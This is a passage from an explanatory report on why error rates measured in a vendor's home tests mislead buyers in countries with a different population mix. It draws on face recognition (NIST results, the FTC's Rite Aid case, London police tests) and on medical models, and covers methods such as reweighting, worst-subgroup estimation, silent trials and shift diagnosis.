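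In 2019 Grother and colleagues found several algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. These included algorithms from Idemia, which has publicly described its method, and NEC-3, which was on many measures the most accurate algorithm they had tested. Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks also supplied algorithms with stable rates across groups. NEC-3's accuracy suggests that an algorithm can keep its FPIR steady across groups without missing many more matches.

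The groups that benefit may still have more of their true matches missed. With most algorithms in those tests, searches missed black men less often than white men. The exceptions included algorithms from Idemia, Aware and Tevian, three of the six developers with stable false positive rates. Normalisation could explain this if it acts like a higher threshold for people who resemble many others in the gallery, but Grother and colleagues did not test that explanation.

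The 2019 search tests used US mugshots, so they are only indirect evidence about a gallery of Kenyan or Indian faces. Normalisation makes a score depend on everyone in the gallery, so adding or deleting other people can change whether two photographs match. NIST therefore says that only actual searches, not one-to-one comparisons, can measure how these algorithms perform on different groups.

Vendors replace their algorithms often, so the 2019 list of stable algorithms is too old to buy from. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) described itself as "Top Tier in Fairness" for FPIR, based on NIST's latest search results. A good position in that ranking means that the gaps between groups are small in NIST's gallery. It doesn't show that the FPIR stays flat in a larger gallery or one with a different mix of groups. Buyers should check the figures for the exact version on offer, because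 the same developer may sell some search algorithms whose FPIR stays flat and others whose FPIR does not.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of its stores between 2012 and 2020. The software compared everyone who came in with a watchlist of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other offences, and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the company and announced a settlement the same day. No court ruled on the evidence, so the following details are the FTC's allegations.

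About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, according to the FTC's complaint (2023). But about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. The company had prioritized what it called "urban" areas and stores along public transport routes.

The FTC also said in its press release that false positives were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities than in mainly white ones. The complaint supports this indirectly, stating that alerts in those stores were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores and that alerts with low scores were more likely to be false. Employees recorded thousands of false alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, but they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. The claim is plausible and fits NIST's results, but the complaint gives no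 false positive rate for any kind of area, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

The choice of stores probably affected both who was searched and who was on the watchlist. Most searches were of customers in mainly non-white areas, and the same stores supplied many of the watchlist's faces. The complaint doesn't give the watchlist's racial makeup, so nobody can calculate how much the watchlist and the algorithm each contributed to the problem.

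Poor photographs caused some of the false alerts, regardless of the customers' race. Many images on the watchlist came from security cameras or employees' phones. Over five days, a single image produced more than 900 alerts in more than 130 stores. Another, added in the Bronx in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all the chain's alerts in that period. More than 99% of that image's alerts were in or near Los Angeles. A group's average FMR does not show which individual images match many different people.

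Using a national watchlist increased false matches. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the image. If the watchlist had 20,000 faces and the FMR were 1 in a million, about 2% of innocent customers would trigger an alert. If each store searched only 200 faces from nearby branches, this would fall to 0.02%. Stores would no longer catch thieves from other cities, but few of those thieves were likely to visit.

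The complaint describes employees following customers, searching them, ordering them to leave and calling the police because of false matches. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after one such match. In another case, the system matched a Black woman with an image that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and they called the police before they noticed the mistake. Rite Aid had not asked either of its two vendors for test results, and the first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification.

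The settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and requires it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. The FTC's commissioners approved it 3–0, but because Rite Aid was bankrupt, the order also needed approval from the bankruptcy court and a federal court before it could take effect.

### Searches in Brazil, India and Africa

The formula suggests that false matches should be a bigger problem for police and public agencies in countries where the underrepresented group is the majority. There is little direct evidence to test this. No agency in Brazil, India or any African country appears to have published its FPIR for each group along with the size and makeup of its gallery.

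The available figures do not measure the FPIR. The 2% accuracy that government agencies reported to the Delhi High Court concerned searches for missing people, so it mainly reflects missed matches. Reports of boys matched with girls show that false matches happened, but not how often. São Paulo's conviction data leave out the passers-by whom police stopped and released, the people an FPIR counts.

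NIST's results for Nigerians and Kenyans are the closest substitute, but a buyer can't simply multiply them by the size of a local gallery, because the one-to-one rates apply to a threshold that is far too low for a search. At the Innovatrics rate for young Kenyan men, 372 per million, about 98% of searches of a gallery of 10,000 young Kenyan men would return a stranger. At the rate for young Polish men, 42 per million, about 34% of searches of a Polish gallery of the same size would return a stranger, which is still too many for the search to be useful. The buyer needs the false match rate between local people at the threshold the search will use.

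Agencies that already run these systems could calculate an overall false positive identification rate (FPIR) from their own records. Nearly everyone who walks past a street camera is absent from the gallery, so the FPIR is roughly the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces searched. If the cameras search a million faces and officers find that 500 alerts were wrong, the FPIR is about 0.05%. The calculation doesn't require data on race, but officers would have to record the outcome of every alert, which Rite Aid's staff mostly didn't do.

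The overall rate is also more informative in these countries than in the vendor's home market. In the worked example, the overall FPIR after the move was 12.6%, close to the 13.9% for dark-skinned people, because they made up most of the searches. The overall rate would still hide a high rate for a smaller group.

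## Why a good test result at home can mislead

Until a system is running, an agency cannot count its own false alerts and has to rely mostly on the vendor's test results. Those results can be accurate and follow common testing practice but still mislead a buyer in another country.

### One score for everyone

The simplest practice is to report one average error for all test patients. In the 90/10 case that average is 2.8%, which is correct for the home country. The model passes because only a tenth of the test patients belong to B, so an error five times as high for them raises the average by only 0.8 percentage points. If the vendor had reported the errors separately, 10% for B and 2% for everyone else, the buyer could have calculated the 9.2% error it will get. A buyer who compares vendors on such averages may also pick the wrong one, since their ranking can reverse when the mix of patients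 changes.

Reporting by group helps only if the groups are narrow enough. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 5.5% for Black people when the British police algorithm is set to a threshold of 0.8. That figure is an average of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, so it is almost fourteen times the rate for Black men and little more than half the rate for Black women. The FPIR also varied with age. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. A single figure for the whole test would be about 2.7%, which is not close to the rate for any of these groups.

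The laboratory built its gallery from about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. This makes the groups easy to compare, but the error rates would change with a different gallery, and rates that are equal at home can become unequal abroad. The laboratory also points out that a false match in a police search harms the person in the database, not the unknown person in the probe, so rates by the probe's group describe the wrong people. The two usually belong to the same group, which makes this less of a problem.

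### A separate threshold for each group

Researchers often set each group's threshold to give the same false match rate, then compare the groups' false non-match rates. This measures how well an algorithm would separate strangers from same-person pairs if the operator used a different threshold for each group, which almost no operator does. In the bell-curve example, where strangers in B score 5 points higher than strangers in A, researchers would test B at a threshold of 72.2, where the system misses 3.7% of matches, against 1.1% in A. But the operator uses 67.2 for everyone, so the system misses 1.1% in both groups, and B's problem is false matches. If B's same-person scores are also 5 points higher, the researchers will find no difference between the groups, even though B still has more false matches at the operator's threshold.

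Grother and colleagues advise readers to discount a study by El Khiyari and colleagues partly for this reason. That study compared 724 people, balanced by race and sex, and found lower error rates for men, older people and white people. It reported missed matches at a fixed false match rate and didn't explain how it paired strangers.

Grother and colleagues ask testers to report both error rates for every group at the threshold the operator will use. In its own tables, however, NIST measures false matches at a threshold that gives an overall FMR of 30 per million, but missed matches at one that gives 10 per million, so a buyer who reads an algorithm's two rows together is looking at two different settings.

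Separate thresholds suit an agency that resets the threshold using local people, nearly all of whom belong to B, because the agency will get roughly B's results at B's own threshold.

### Strangers paired at random

Measuring a false match rate (FMR) requires pairs of strangers, and the easiest way to get them is to pair people at random. Grother and colleagues think testers took this habit from fingerprint testing, where it does little harm. Random pairing is a bigger problem with faces. In *Feature Vector Clustering*, Vemury, Howard and Sirotin (2022) report that 80% of false matches in face recognition were between people of the same race and gender, while false matches in iris recognition showed no such pattern. In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) looked for the effect in five commercial face algorithms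 and one iris algorithm.

Random pairing gives a low FMR because few of the pairs look alike. Grother and colleagues sorted people by 24 countries of birth, five age bands and two sexes, which makes 240 groups. If the groups were the same size, only one random pair in 240 would come from the same group. The other 239 would rarely produce a false match, so the average over all pairs could be a small fraction of the rate among similar people. This is how random pairing can understate false matches by a factor of about 100, as it did in the test for the US Department of Homeland Security.

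NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex to the main study, describes an experiment that made the pairs more alike in steps. The researchers ran 195 billion comparisons on 883,356 portraits, starting with random pairs and then requiring the same sex, age band or country, or some combination of these. They had set each algorithm's threshold on a different population, US mugshots, to give a false match rate (FMR) of 30 per million.

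For an algorithm from Imperial College London, the false match rate (FMR) in each country was more than ten times as high for pairs matched on sex, age and country of birth as for random pairs. Among pairs of the same sex and country but any age, the FMR was 46 per million for people born in Poland, which is close to the target of 30 per million, and 2,400 per million for people born in Vietnam, which is 80 times the target.

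Vemury and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that checks people against their driving licences, with a threshold set for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. A thief would look for a licence whose owner resembles him, so the real rate "may be more like 1 in 10". That estimate is probably too high, because the gap between similar and dissimilar pairs tends to shrink at lenient thresholds. The researchers also warn that reviewers find it harder to reject a false match with someone of the same race and gender.

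Random pairs of people do represent the case where a stranger finds a lost phone and tries to unlock it, but the tester still has to draw the pairs from the country where people will use the phone. A buyer needs the false match rate (FMR) among people of the same sex, age band and origin, for each group, at one threshold.

### Too few people to find a difference

A vendor may do all this and find no false matches in group B, but how much that proves depends on the number of comparisons. If the true FMR is *p*, the chance of seeing no false matches in *N* independent comparisons is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*Np*). This falls to 5% when *Np* is about 3, the basis of the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that an FMR is below 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 comparisons with no false matches. With only 10,000, the true rate could still be 0.03%, thirty times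 the target.

If the tester pairs people at random and B makes up 10% of them, it takes 30 million comparisons to get 300,000 pairs of B people. Comparing each of 776 B people with all the others would give just over 300,000 pairs, but they wouldn't be independent, so the tester would need somewhat more people.

Large tests can have small groups too. According to NIST's *Annex 12*, the mugshot tests had 1,954,864 same-person comparisons for Black men and 10,995 for Asian women. The smaller number is still enough for a fair estimate. If the system missed 0.5% of the Asian women's matches, the tester would see about 55 misses, and the measured rate would typically be off by less than 0.1 percentage points. Few vendors have this much data.

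London's police have relied on a much smaller count. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the National Physical Laboratory's test of their live system. The system made no false matches at thresholds of 0.64 or higher and eight at 0.60 to 0.62, with no statistically significant difference between groups (Biometric Update, *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*). *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a summary on a British police website, presents this as evidence that the system has settings without significant differences. Pete Fussey, the former reviewer of the force's trials, objected that the police were relying on "just seven false matches" (Biometric Update, *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*).

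Whether there were seven or eight false matches, Fussey is right that the number is too small. If two groups had equal numbers of searches and eight false matches between them, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all eight fell in the same group. That would happen about 17% of the time if one group's true rate were four times the other's, and about 47% of the time if it were ten times the other's.

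The police have a point that the system should make fewer false matches on the street than it did in the test, because the test's watchlist had 178,000 faces, about 20 times the usual size. But a low overall rate doesn't show that the groups' rates are equal. Differences between groups did appear at lower thresholds, where there were more errors to count. Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy points out that the force's ten trial deployments from 2016 to 2019 used a threshold of 0.55, at which the laboratory's findings imply worse results for Black people than for white people.

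The 2025 police database test has the same weakness. It found no false positives in 3,914 searches at a threshold of 0.9, and under the National Physical Laboratory's criteria a system with no false positives counts as equitable. But only 60 of the 401 volunteers were Black women, and they supplied roughly 590 of the searches. By the rule of three, their true FPIR could be as high as 0.5%. It could be higher still, because each woman supplied about ten photographs, and a woman who resembles someone in the gallery in one photograph probably does in the others.

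Small numbers can also distort the measured size of a real difference. At a threshold of 0.8, white people's FPIR of 0.04% means no more than about one false positive, while Black people had about 60. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, but one group had too few errors to tell whether the true ratio is 30 or 300.

Tests of medical models run short of data even sooner, because the miss rate is measured only on patients who have the disease. If a test includes 100 patients from group B and 15% have the disease, only 15 count toward the miss rate. If the model misses four of them, the measured miss rate is 27%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 52%.

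### Calibration that only looks worse

Small samples can also make a group's results look worse than they are, usually when the tester measures **expected calibration error (ECE)**. To calculate ECE, the tester sorts the predictions into ranges, takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed rate in each range, and averages these differences. Chance pushes the observed rate a little above or below the prediction, and because ECE ignores the direction, these chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

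Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk for a set of patients. With 1,000 such patients, the observed rate will differ from 20% by about 1 percentage point on average, and with 50 patients, by about 4.5 points. A tester with 1,000 A patients and 50 B patients would wrongly conclude that the model is much worse calibrated for B.

In *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect malignant skin lesions, using a Brazilian data set with about 20 light-skinned cases for every dark-skinned one. The network's ability to separate malignant from benign lesions did not differ significantly between the two groups, but several calibration measures were significantly worse for dark skin. When the researchers cut the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one, these differences disappeared.

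A smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect, so researchers repeated the comparison on simulated data with known true probabilities. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, expected calibration error (ECE) was higher on a tenth of the data than on all of it. Measures based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, hardly changed. The effect of sample size was most visible in well-calibrated models, so it matters most after a developer has recalibrated the model.

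The result shows that the original gap was not evidence of poor calibration on dark skin, but it doesn't establish that calibration on dark skin was good. Only about 70 of the images with a recorded skin tone were of dark skin, so each test set probably had about 14. A buyer abroad with thousands of B patients would measure a lower ECE for the same model and might wrongly conclude that it works better there.

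### When the test data are a selected sample

Suppose the vendor has plenty of B patients and reports their results separately. The comparison can still mislead, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, explain. (A **disaggregated evaluation** is one that reports results group by group.)

Even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups. Suppose that, based on the available data, half of the patients in group A have a 2% risk and half have a 98% risk, while half of those in group B have a 20% risk and half have an 80% risk. A model that predicts these risks exactly will still misclassify 2% of group A and 20% of group B. More training data can't close that gap, though a better diagnostic measurement might.

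How patients got into the data also matters. In one of their simulations, the records include 80% of people without the disease in both groups, but half of the cases in group A and only a quarter in group B. For every 1,000 people in each group with a true risk of 20%, the records for A contain 100 cases and 640 non-cases, a rate of 13.5%. The records for B contain 50 cases and 640 non-cases, a rate of 7.2%.

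A model trained on these records will predict a 13.5% risk for A patients and 7.2% for B patients, although both have a 20% risk. If the developer tests it on other records from the same source, it will appear perfectly calibrated in each group. A larger test won't reveal the error, because the test data are missing cases too. In a country where 90% of people belong to B, the model would predict about a third of the true risk for most patients.

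What can go wrong depends on what determined who entered the records. Pfohl and colleagues work this out for the best possible model that uses both the patient's data and the patient's group:

- If entry depended only on the group or on data the model receives, the model stays calibrated in the full population.
- If entry depended only on the outcome, the probabilities are wrong, but by the same factor in the odds for both groups. For example, if the records include 80% of cases and 40% of non-cases, a true risk of 20% becomes 33% for everyone. The correction for a change in prevalence repairs this.
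- If entry depended on the outcome together with the group or the patient's data, equal calibration in the records doesn't imply equal calibration outside them.

Comparing miss rates and false alarm rates is no safer. In their analysis, the best model is sure to have equal rates across groups in the full population only if the groups differ only in prevalence, the model doesn't use the group, and entry to the records didn't depend on the group. Whether these conditions hold can't be checked from the records alone, so someone has to know how the hospital recruited or referred its patients. This matters because results can depend heavily on recruitment, as with the tuberculosis software, whose sensitivity at the same threshold differed greatly between studies that found their patients in different ways.

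A gap between groups in a test at home can have at least four causes, only one of which is a fault in the model.

| Source of the gap | How a tester can recognise it |
|---|---|
| The model fits B poorly | The gap shrinks with more B records in training or a separate model for B |
| B's data are less informative, or B's risks are spread differently | The gap remains however well the model fits |
| The test has too few B people | The gap is within the margin of error and may vanish in a larger sample |
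| B people entered the test data in a different way from A people | The gap changes when the tester recruits people differently and leaves the model alone |

An experiment by Pfohl and colleagues on Californian census data probably shows poor fit. A model that predicted income was miscalibrated for a group labelled "Other", which made up 8,910 of about 950,000 people. Giving the model each person's group as an input didn't fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. They suggest that the group's small share of the data may be the reason.

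They also propose a way to find out whether a known difference explains a gap. If B patients are older, the tester can reweight the whole test set to match B's age distribution, then compare the resulting error with B's actual error. If the two errors agree, age accounts for the gap. But they warn that this can excuse a bad model. The risk is serious for an underrepresented group. If the model does badly on older patients because it saw few of them in training, the reweighted error will still agree with B's error, and the tester will blame B's age when the cause is a shortage of training data.

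### When one score is enough

A single average is a fair measure of average error if the test population matches the intended users. If the company in the 90/10 case tests its model on 1,000 patients drawn at random from the new country, the average error will be about 9.2%, which is what the clinics will get. The test doesn't need a record of anyone's group, and about 900 of the patients will belong to B, so it gives more evidence about B than a home test with 100 of them. For this buyer, the local average is better evidence than a detailed breakdown from abroad.

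The test has to match real use in everything that affects the error. In face recognition, that includes the pairs of strangers, the gallery, the cameras and the threshold. The volunteers in the 2025 police test, for example, posed for clear photographs with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police often search with images from security cameras.

The vendor's test sample also has to match the people the system will process, who may differ from the buyer's customers as a whole. A sample that represented Rite Aid's customers across all its stores, for instance, would not have matched the people its cameras scanned.

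Even when a test set has the same mix of groups as the deployment population, the average error rate doesn't show how errors are divided between the groups, and it no longer predicts performance if the mix changes again. If the company later sells the model to a clinic in a district where half the patients belong to A, the average will be 6%, which nobody could have predicted from the 9.2% alone.

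## Tests that predict behaviour in the new population

Testing on a random sample of local patients gives the best forecast, but buyers rarely have such a sample when they choose a vendor. They can start with tests that use existing results and save the slow, expensive ones for the systems that pass.

### Reweight the published results

The cheapest test applies the average-error formula to published results. The buyer needs each group's error rate at the threshold it will use, the number of people each rate is based on, and each group's share of the local population the system will handle.

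The forecast depends most on the group with the fewest test patients, so the number tested from that group matters. Suppose the vendor in the 90/10 case tested 1,000 patients at home and found 18 errors among 900 A patients and 10 among 100 B patients. The average error rate at home is 2.8%, with a margin of about 1 percentage point either way. Reweighting to the new country's shares gives a forecast of 9.2%, but the true error rate for B patients could plausibly be from 5.5% to 17.4%, so the forecast ranges from about 5% to 16%. To narrow that range to 2 points either way, the vendor would have to test about 700 B patients. An error in the local shares matters less here. If B's share turns out to be 80% instead of 90%, the forecast falls by only 0.8 points.

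NIST's summary tables for face recognition don't contain enough data for this calculation. They give the best and worst false match rate (FMR) among the 50 groups and ratios between regions, sexes and ages, but not all 50 rates. For the false non-match rate (FNMR), they give only the best and worst region of birth. A buyer in Nairobi can treat the worst rate as a cautious forecast, or ask the vendor for the rates behind the table. NIST measures false matches on high-quality portraits, and false non-matches by comparing such portraits with medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks. Neither rate shows how well the software will work with a camera above a shop door.

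A buyer of a medical model can reweight by disease rate as well as by group. The expected cost that Godau and colleagues recommend is

expected cost = Σₖ P(*k*) Σⱼ *c*ₖⱼ *R*ₖⱼ

Here P(*k*) is the local share of people whose true class is *k*, *R*ₖⱼ is the fraction of them that the model puts in class *j*, and *c*ₖⱼ is the cost of that decision. For example, the two-score model from earlier gives its higher score to 70% of people with the disease and 20% of those without it. Suppose a missed case costs ten times as much as an unnecessary referral. The table gives the cost per person in units of one unnecessary referral.

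| Policy | Home country (30% have the disease) | New country (5% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Refer people with the higher score | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Refer nobody | 3.00 | 0.50 |

In its home country, using the model is worse than referring everyone, because the disease is so common that even people with the lower score are worth scanning. In the new country, using it is the best of the three policies. A buyer could calculate this from two published error rates and a local estimate of prevalence, perhaps from medical records or a health survey. The calculation assumes a pure prior shift, and Godau and colleagues still call for a check on data from the new site.

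### Estimate the error of the worst subgroup

Reweighting works only for groups with reported figures. If the vendor reported only one figure for the whole of B, reweighting would miss a high error among older women in B, for example.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, offer a way to look for such groups without naming them in advance. Their method estimates the highest average loss over all subgroups that make up at least a fraction α of the test data. In symbols, the quantity is

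*W*(α) = the largest value of E[*μ*(*Z*)] over all subgroups of size α or more

*Z* is the list of attributes that may define a subgroup, such as age, sex, ethnicity and clinic, and *μ*(*Z*) is the model's average loss on people with those attributes. The worst subgroup is the fraction α of people with the highest *μ*(*Z*), so *W*(α) is the average of *μ*(*Z*) over that subgroup. Investors use the same measure, called conditional value-at-risk, for the average loss in their worst scenarios.

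Nobody can observe *μ*(*Z*) directly, so the method estimates it first:

1. Split the test records into, say, five parts and set one aside.
2. On the other four, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from the attributes in *Z*.
3. Use the second model to predict the loss for each person in the part set aside, and pick out the fraction α with the highest predictions.
4. Average their predicted losses, then add the average difference between their actual and predicted losses.
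5. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside in turn, and average the five results.

Because of the correction in step 4, the estimate is in effect the actual average loss of the people the second model selected. It will therefore tend to be too low if the second model misses a badly served group.

The error rate among the tenth of people with the highest actual losses is a poor predictor of the error rate in a new country. In the home test, that tenth would contain all 28 errors, for an error rate of 28%. But those people may have nothing in common except high losses, and no country's population consists only of such people.

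The size α has to be no larger than the underrepresented group's share of the test data. In the 90/10 case, with errors of 2% on A and 10% on B and no other differences between patients, the results are:

| Smallest subgroup considered (α) | Highest average error |
|---|---|
| 100% (everyone) | 2.8% |
| 50% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 10.0% |

When α is 20%, the worst subgroup contains all of B and an equal number of A patients, whose low error hides half of B's excess error. At 11%, nine-tenths of the worst subgroup are B patients, as in the new country, and the result matches the reweighted forecast. At 10%, the subgroup is B alone, so the result also applies to a district where everyone belongs to B. The right α depends on B's 10% share of the vendor's test, even though B makes up 90% of the buyer's population. If the buyer is worried about a part of B, such as its older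 women, α has to be smaller still.

Smaller values of α make the test less precise, because with α at 10%, a test of 1,000 people uses only about 100 of them. Li and colleagues suggest using the size of a known group as a guide. For warfarin, a blood thinner, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of their data, so they set α to 5%.

A buyer can also do the calculation in reverse, setting the highest error it will accept and finding the smallest subgroup size at which the model meets that limit. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness. In the example, a limit of 6% gives a certificate of 20%, which provides no guarantee about B.

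Li and colleagues tested the method on real choices between models. They compared four models for predicting the right dose of warfarin, which can differ tenfold between patients, using data from 4,788 people. The simplest, a linear regression, did about as well as the more complex models at every subgroup size, which is a good reason to use it. But every model did much worse on small subgroups, with a loss up to six times the average for the worst 5% of patients.

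The second choice was between four neural networks that identify land use, such as an airport or a farm, in satellite images. The researchers ran their test on images from 2003 to 2013, then checked it against images from 2016 to 2018.

| Network | Average loss, 2003–2013 | Accuracy, 2003–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
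| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the older images. CLIP WiSE-FT, which started from a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had the lowest loss on the worst subgroups, and it turned out best on the later images. This is encouraging, though picking the best of four networks once could be luck. The method ranked the networks correctly but didn't make any of them good, and 38% would be a poor result for an African buyer.

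The test needs individual test records, so a buyer will usually have to ask the vendor to run it. It also covers only subgroups of the people in the vendor's data. If no one in that data has a particular disease or was scanned on a particular machine, the test can't show how the model handles such patients, whatever the value of α.

### Run the system on local data without acting on it

A silent trial avoids that limit. The buyer installs the system with the cameras, scanners, records and gallery it plans to use, and runs it on real people as they arrive. Nobody sees the outputs until the trial is over, so staff keep making decisions as they did before.

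Hiding the model's outputs during a test protects patients and passers-by from an unproven system. It also prevents the outputs from changing the outcomes used to judge the model. If a doctor sees a warning and prevents the complication, the model appears to have been wrong about that patient.

In their review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) call for tests on representative, consecutive patients, meaning everyone who arrives, not just those with convenient records. A trial also has to confirm the outcome for people with low scores, including those without symptoms. The Manila tuberculosis project never tested people with low scores and no symptoms. Where testing everyone costs too much, the clinic can test a random tenth of the people with low scores and count each of them ten times in the analysis.

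The system should save every score, not just the alerts. The buyer can then calculate what would have happened at any threshold, without a second trial.

These rough sample sizes for the main measurements assume that the tester draws people at random. The calibration figures are for a model with an AUROC of about 0.8 where 10% of patients have the outcome.

| Measurement | What the tester has to confirm | How much is enough |
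|---|---|---|
| FMR at the operating threshold | Who is in each photograph | 1,400 people of similar age and the same sex, one photograph each, measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20% |
| FNMR at the operating threshold | That two photographs show the same person | 1,500 people, two photographs each, measure a rate of 1% to within 0.5 points |
| Alerts per day | Nothing | A few ordinary days |
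| Share of alerts that are correct | Whether each alert is right | 100 alerts measure it to within 10 points |
| Share of people in the gallery whom the search finds | Which passers-by are in the gallery | 140 volunteers, added to the gallery, measure a rate of 90% to within 5 points |
| Calibration intercept | Each patient's outcome | 100 cases measure the error in the odds to within about 25% |
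| Calibration slope | Each patient's outcome | 100 cases measure it to within 0.2, and 400 to within 0.1 |

The FMR margin is somewhat optimistic, because the pairs aren't independent.

Some of these measurements are much quicker than others. A camera network that scans 100,000 people a day would reveal a rise in the false positive identification rate (FPIR) like the one in the watchlist example, from 1.9% to 12.6%, within a day. A clinic where 5% of patients have the disease needs about 2,000 patients to get 100 cases. With 100 cases, it can find a baseline error like the fourfold one at the Kenyan triage hospitals and detect a slope of 0.55, but it can't tell a slope of 0.85 from a perfect one. For a model that predicts events ten years ahead, a silent trial can show whether the inputs and average risks look sensible, but not whether the predictions come true.

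The trial will measure the most common local group best. If A patients make up 10% of arrivals, the clinic needs ten times as many arrivals to measure the intercept as well for them as for all patients together. Godau and colleagues list season among the common causes of changes in prevalence, so a trial can also end too soon. For example, one that ran only in the dry season could miss the effect of malaria on a children's triage model.

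### Find the cause of a drop

A silent trial can show that a system performs worse in the new population than where it was developed, but not necessarily why, because many things differ between the two places. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the drop in performance into parts that need different fixes. Their method requires only enough labelled local data to evaluate the model, far less than training a new one would take.

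The method compares the two places on a **shared population** of people who are reasonably common in both. If *p*(*x*) is how common people with data *x* are at home and *q*(*x*) is how common they are in the new country, the shared population includes them in proportion to

*p*(*x*)*q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*))

People who are very rare in either place get a weight near zero. The increase in average loss is then the sum of three differences:

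1. the loss at home on the shared population, minus the loss at home on the home population;
2. the loss in the new country on the shared population, minus the loss at home on the shared population;
3. the loss in the new country on its own population, minus the loss in the new country on the shared population.

The first is large if the new country has more of the people on whom the model already performed poorly at home. The second compares the same kinds of people in both countries, so it is large if people with the same data have different outcomes in the two places. The third is large if the model performs poorly on people who were rare or absent at home.

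To find the shared population, the tester trains a classifier to predict which country a record comes from, using the same data as the original model. With equal numbers of records from both countries, each home record is weighted by the classifier's probability that it came from the new country, and each new record by the probability that it came from the home country. Records whose country the classifier can't determine count the most.

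In the 90/10 case, suppose A and B are the only kinds of patient and the trial finds errors of 2% on A and 14% on B, compared with 2% and 10% at home. The average error rises from 2.8% at home to 12.8% in the new country. The shared population is half A and half B, because A is nine times as common as B at home and B is nine times as common as A in the new country. The error on this shared population is 6% at home and 8% in the new country.

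| Part of the increase | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| More of the patients who were already difficult | 6.0 − 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Same data, different outcomes | 8.0 − 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Patients who were rare at home | 12.8 − 8.0 | 4.8 |

The change in the mix accounts for most of the increase. Cai and colleagues note that the division between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary, so a buyer can add them together. The middle part also needs careful interpretation, because B's 4-point rise in error adds 3.6 points to the overall error in a country that is 90% B, but only 2 points on the shared population, where B's share is half.

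The researchers tested the method by using US census data to predict whether people had a job. They built each change into the data themselves, so they knew the right answer.

| Training data | Accuracy in the new population | Main cause found | Repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without people's education; used in Maryland | 61% | Same data, different outcomes | Add education to the West Virginia data | 70% |
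| Only people aged 25 or under; used on all ages | 66% | People who were absent from training | Collect data on all ages | 73% |
| All ages, but too many people aged 25 or under; used on all ages | 69% | Change in the mix | Reweight the existing data | 80% |

The first model was 70% accurate in West Virginia. People in Maryland have more education on average, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. Reweighting the West Virginia records would have done little about that. Adding education to the model raised accuracy in Maryland to 70% without training a new model there. The method showed only that outcomes differed among similar people, so an analyst would have had to identify education as the reason.

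The method can also explain why a repair failed. On the satellite images, a popular technique trained a network to represent the old and new images similarly. This reduced the loss from unfamiliar images but increased the loss from changed outcomes, and the network was no more accurate than an ordinary one.

Differences in equipment can be mistaken for differences in patients. If a new scanner makes every image brighter, the classifier will tell the two hospitals' images apart almost perfectly, and the drop in performance will seem to come from unfamiliar patients even if the patients are the same. There will also be hardly any shared population on which to compare outcomes. An AUROC near 1 for the classifier is therefore a reason to check the equipment first.

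### Check coverage in each group

Some systems give a set of possible answers, such as "eczema or a fungal infection", instead of a single one. Developers usually build these sets with **conformal prediction**. They take labelled cases that the model didn't train on, called calibration cases, and score how unlikely each correct answer was according to the model. They set the threshold at the score that 90% of these cases fall below. For a new patient, the set includes every answer that scores at or below the threshold. The **coverage**, the share of sets that contain the correct answer, is then about 90%.

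That figure is an average over everyone, so, like average error, it can hide a poorly covered group. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) demonstrates this with pictures of birds. The training pictures nearly always showed waterbirds over water, so the networks did poorly on waterbirds on land, which made up 2.5% of the calibration pictures. With the same threshold for every picture, one network's sets contained the right answer for 89% of all pictures but only 51% of waterbirds on land. If 90% of the pictures showed waterbirds on land, overall coverage would fall to about 55%.

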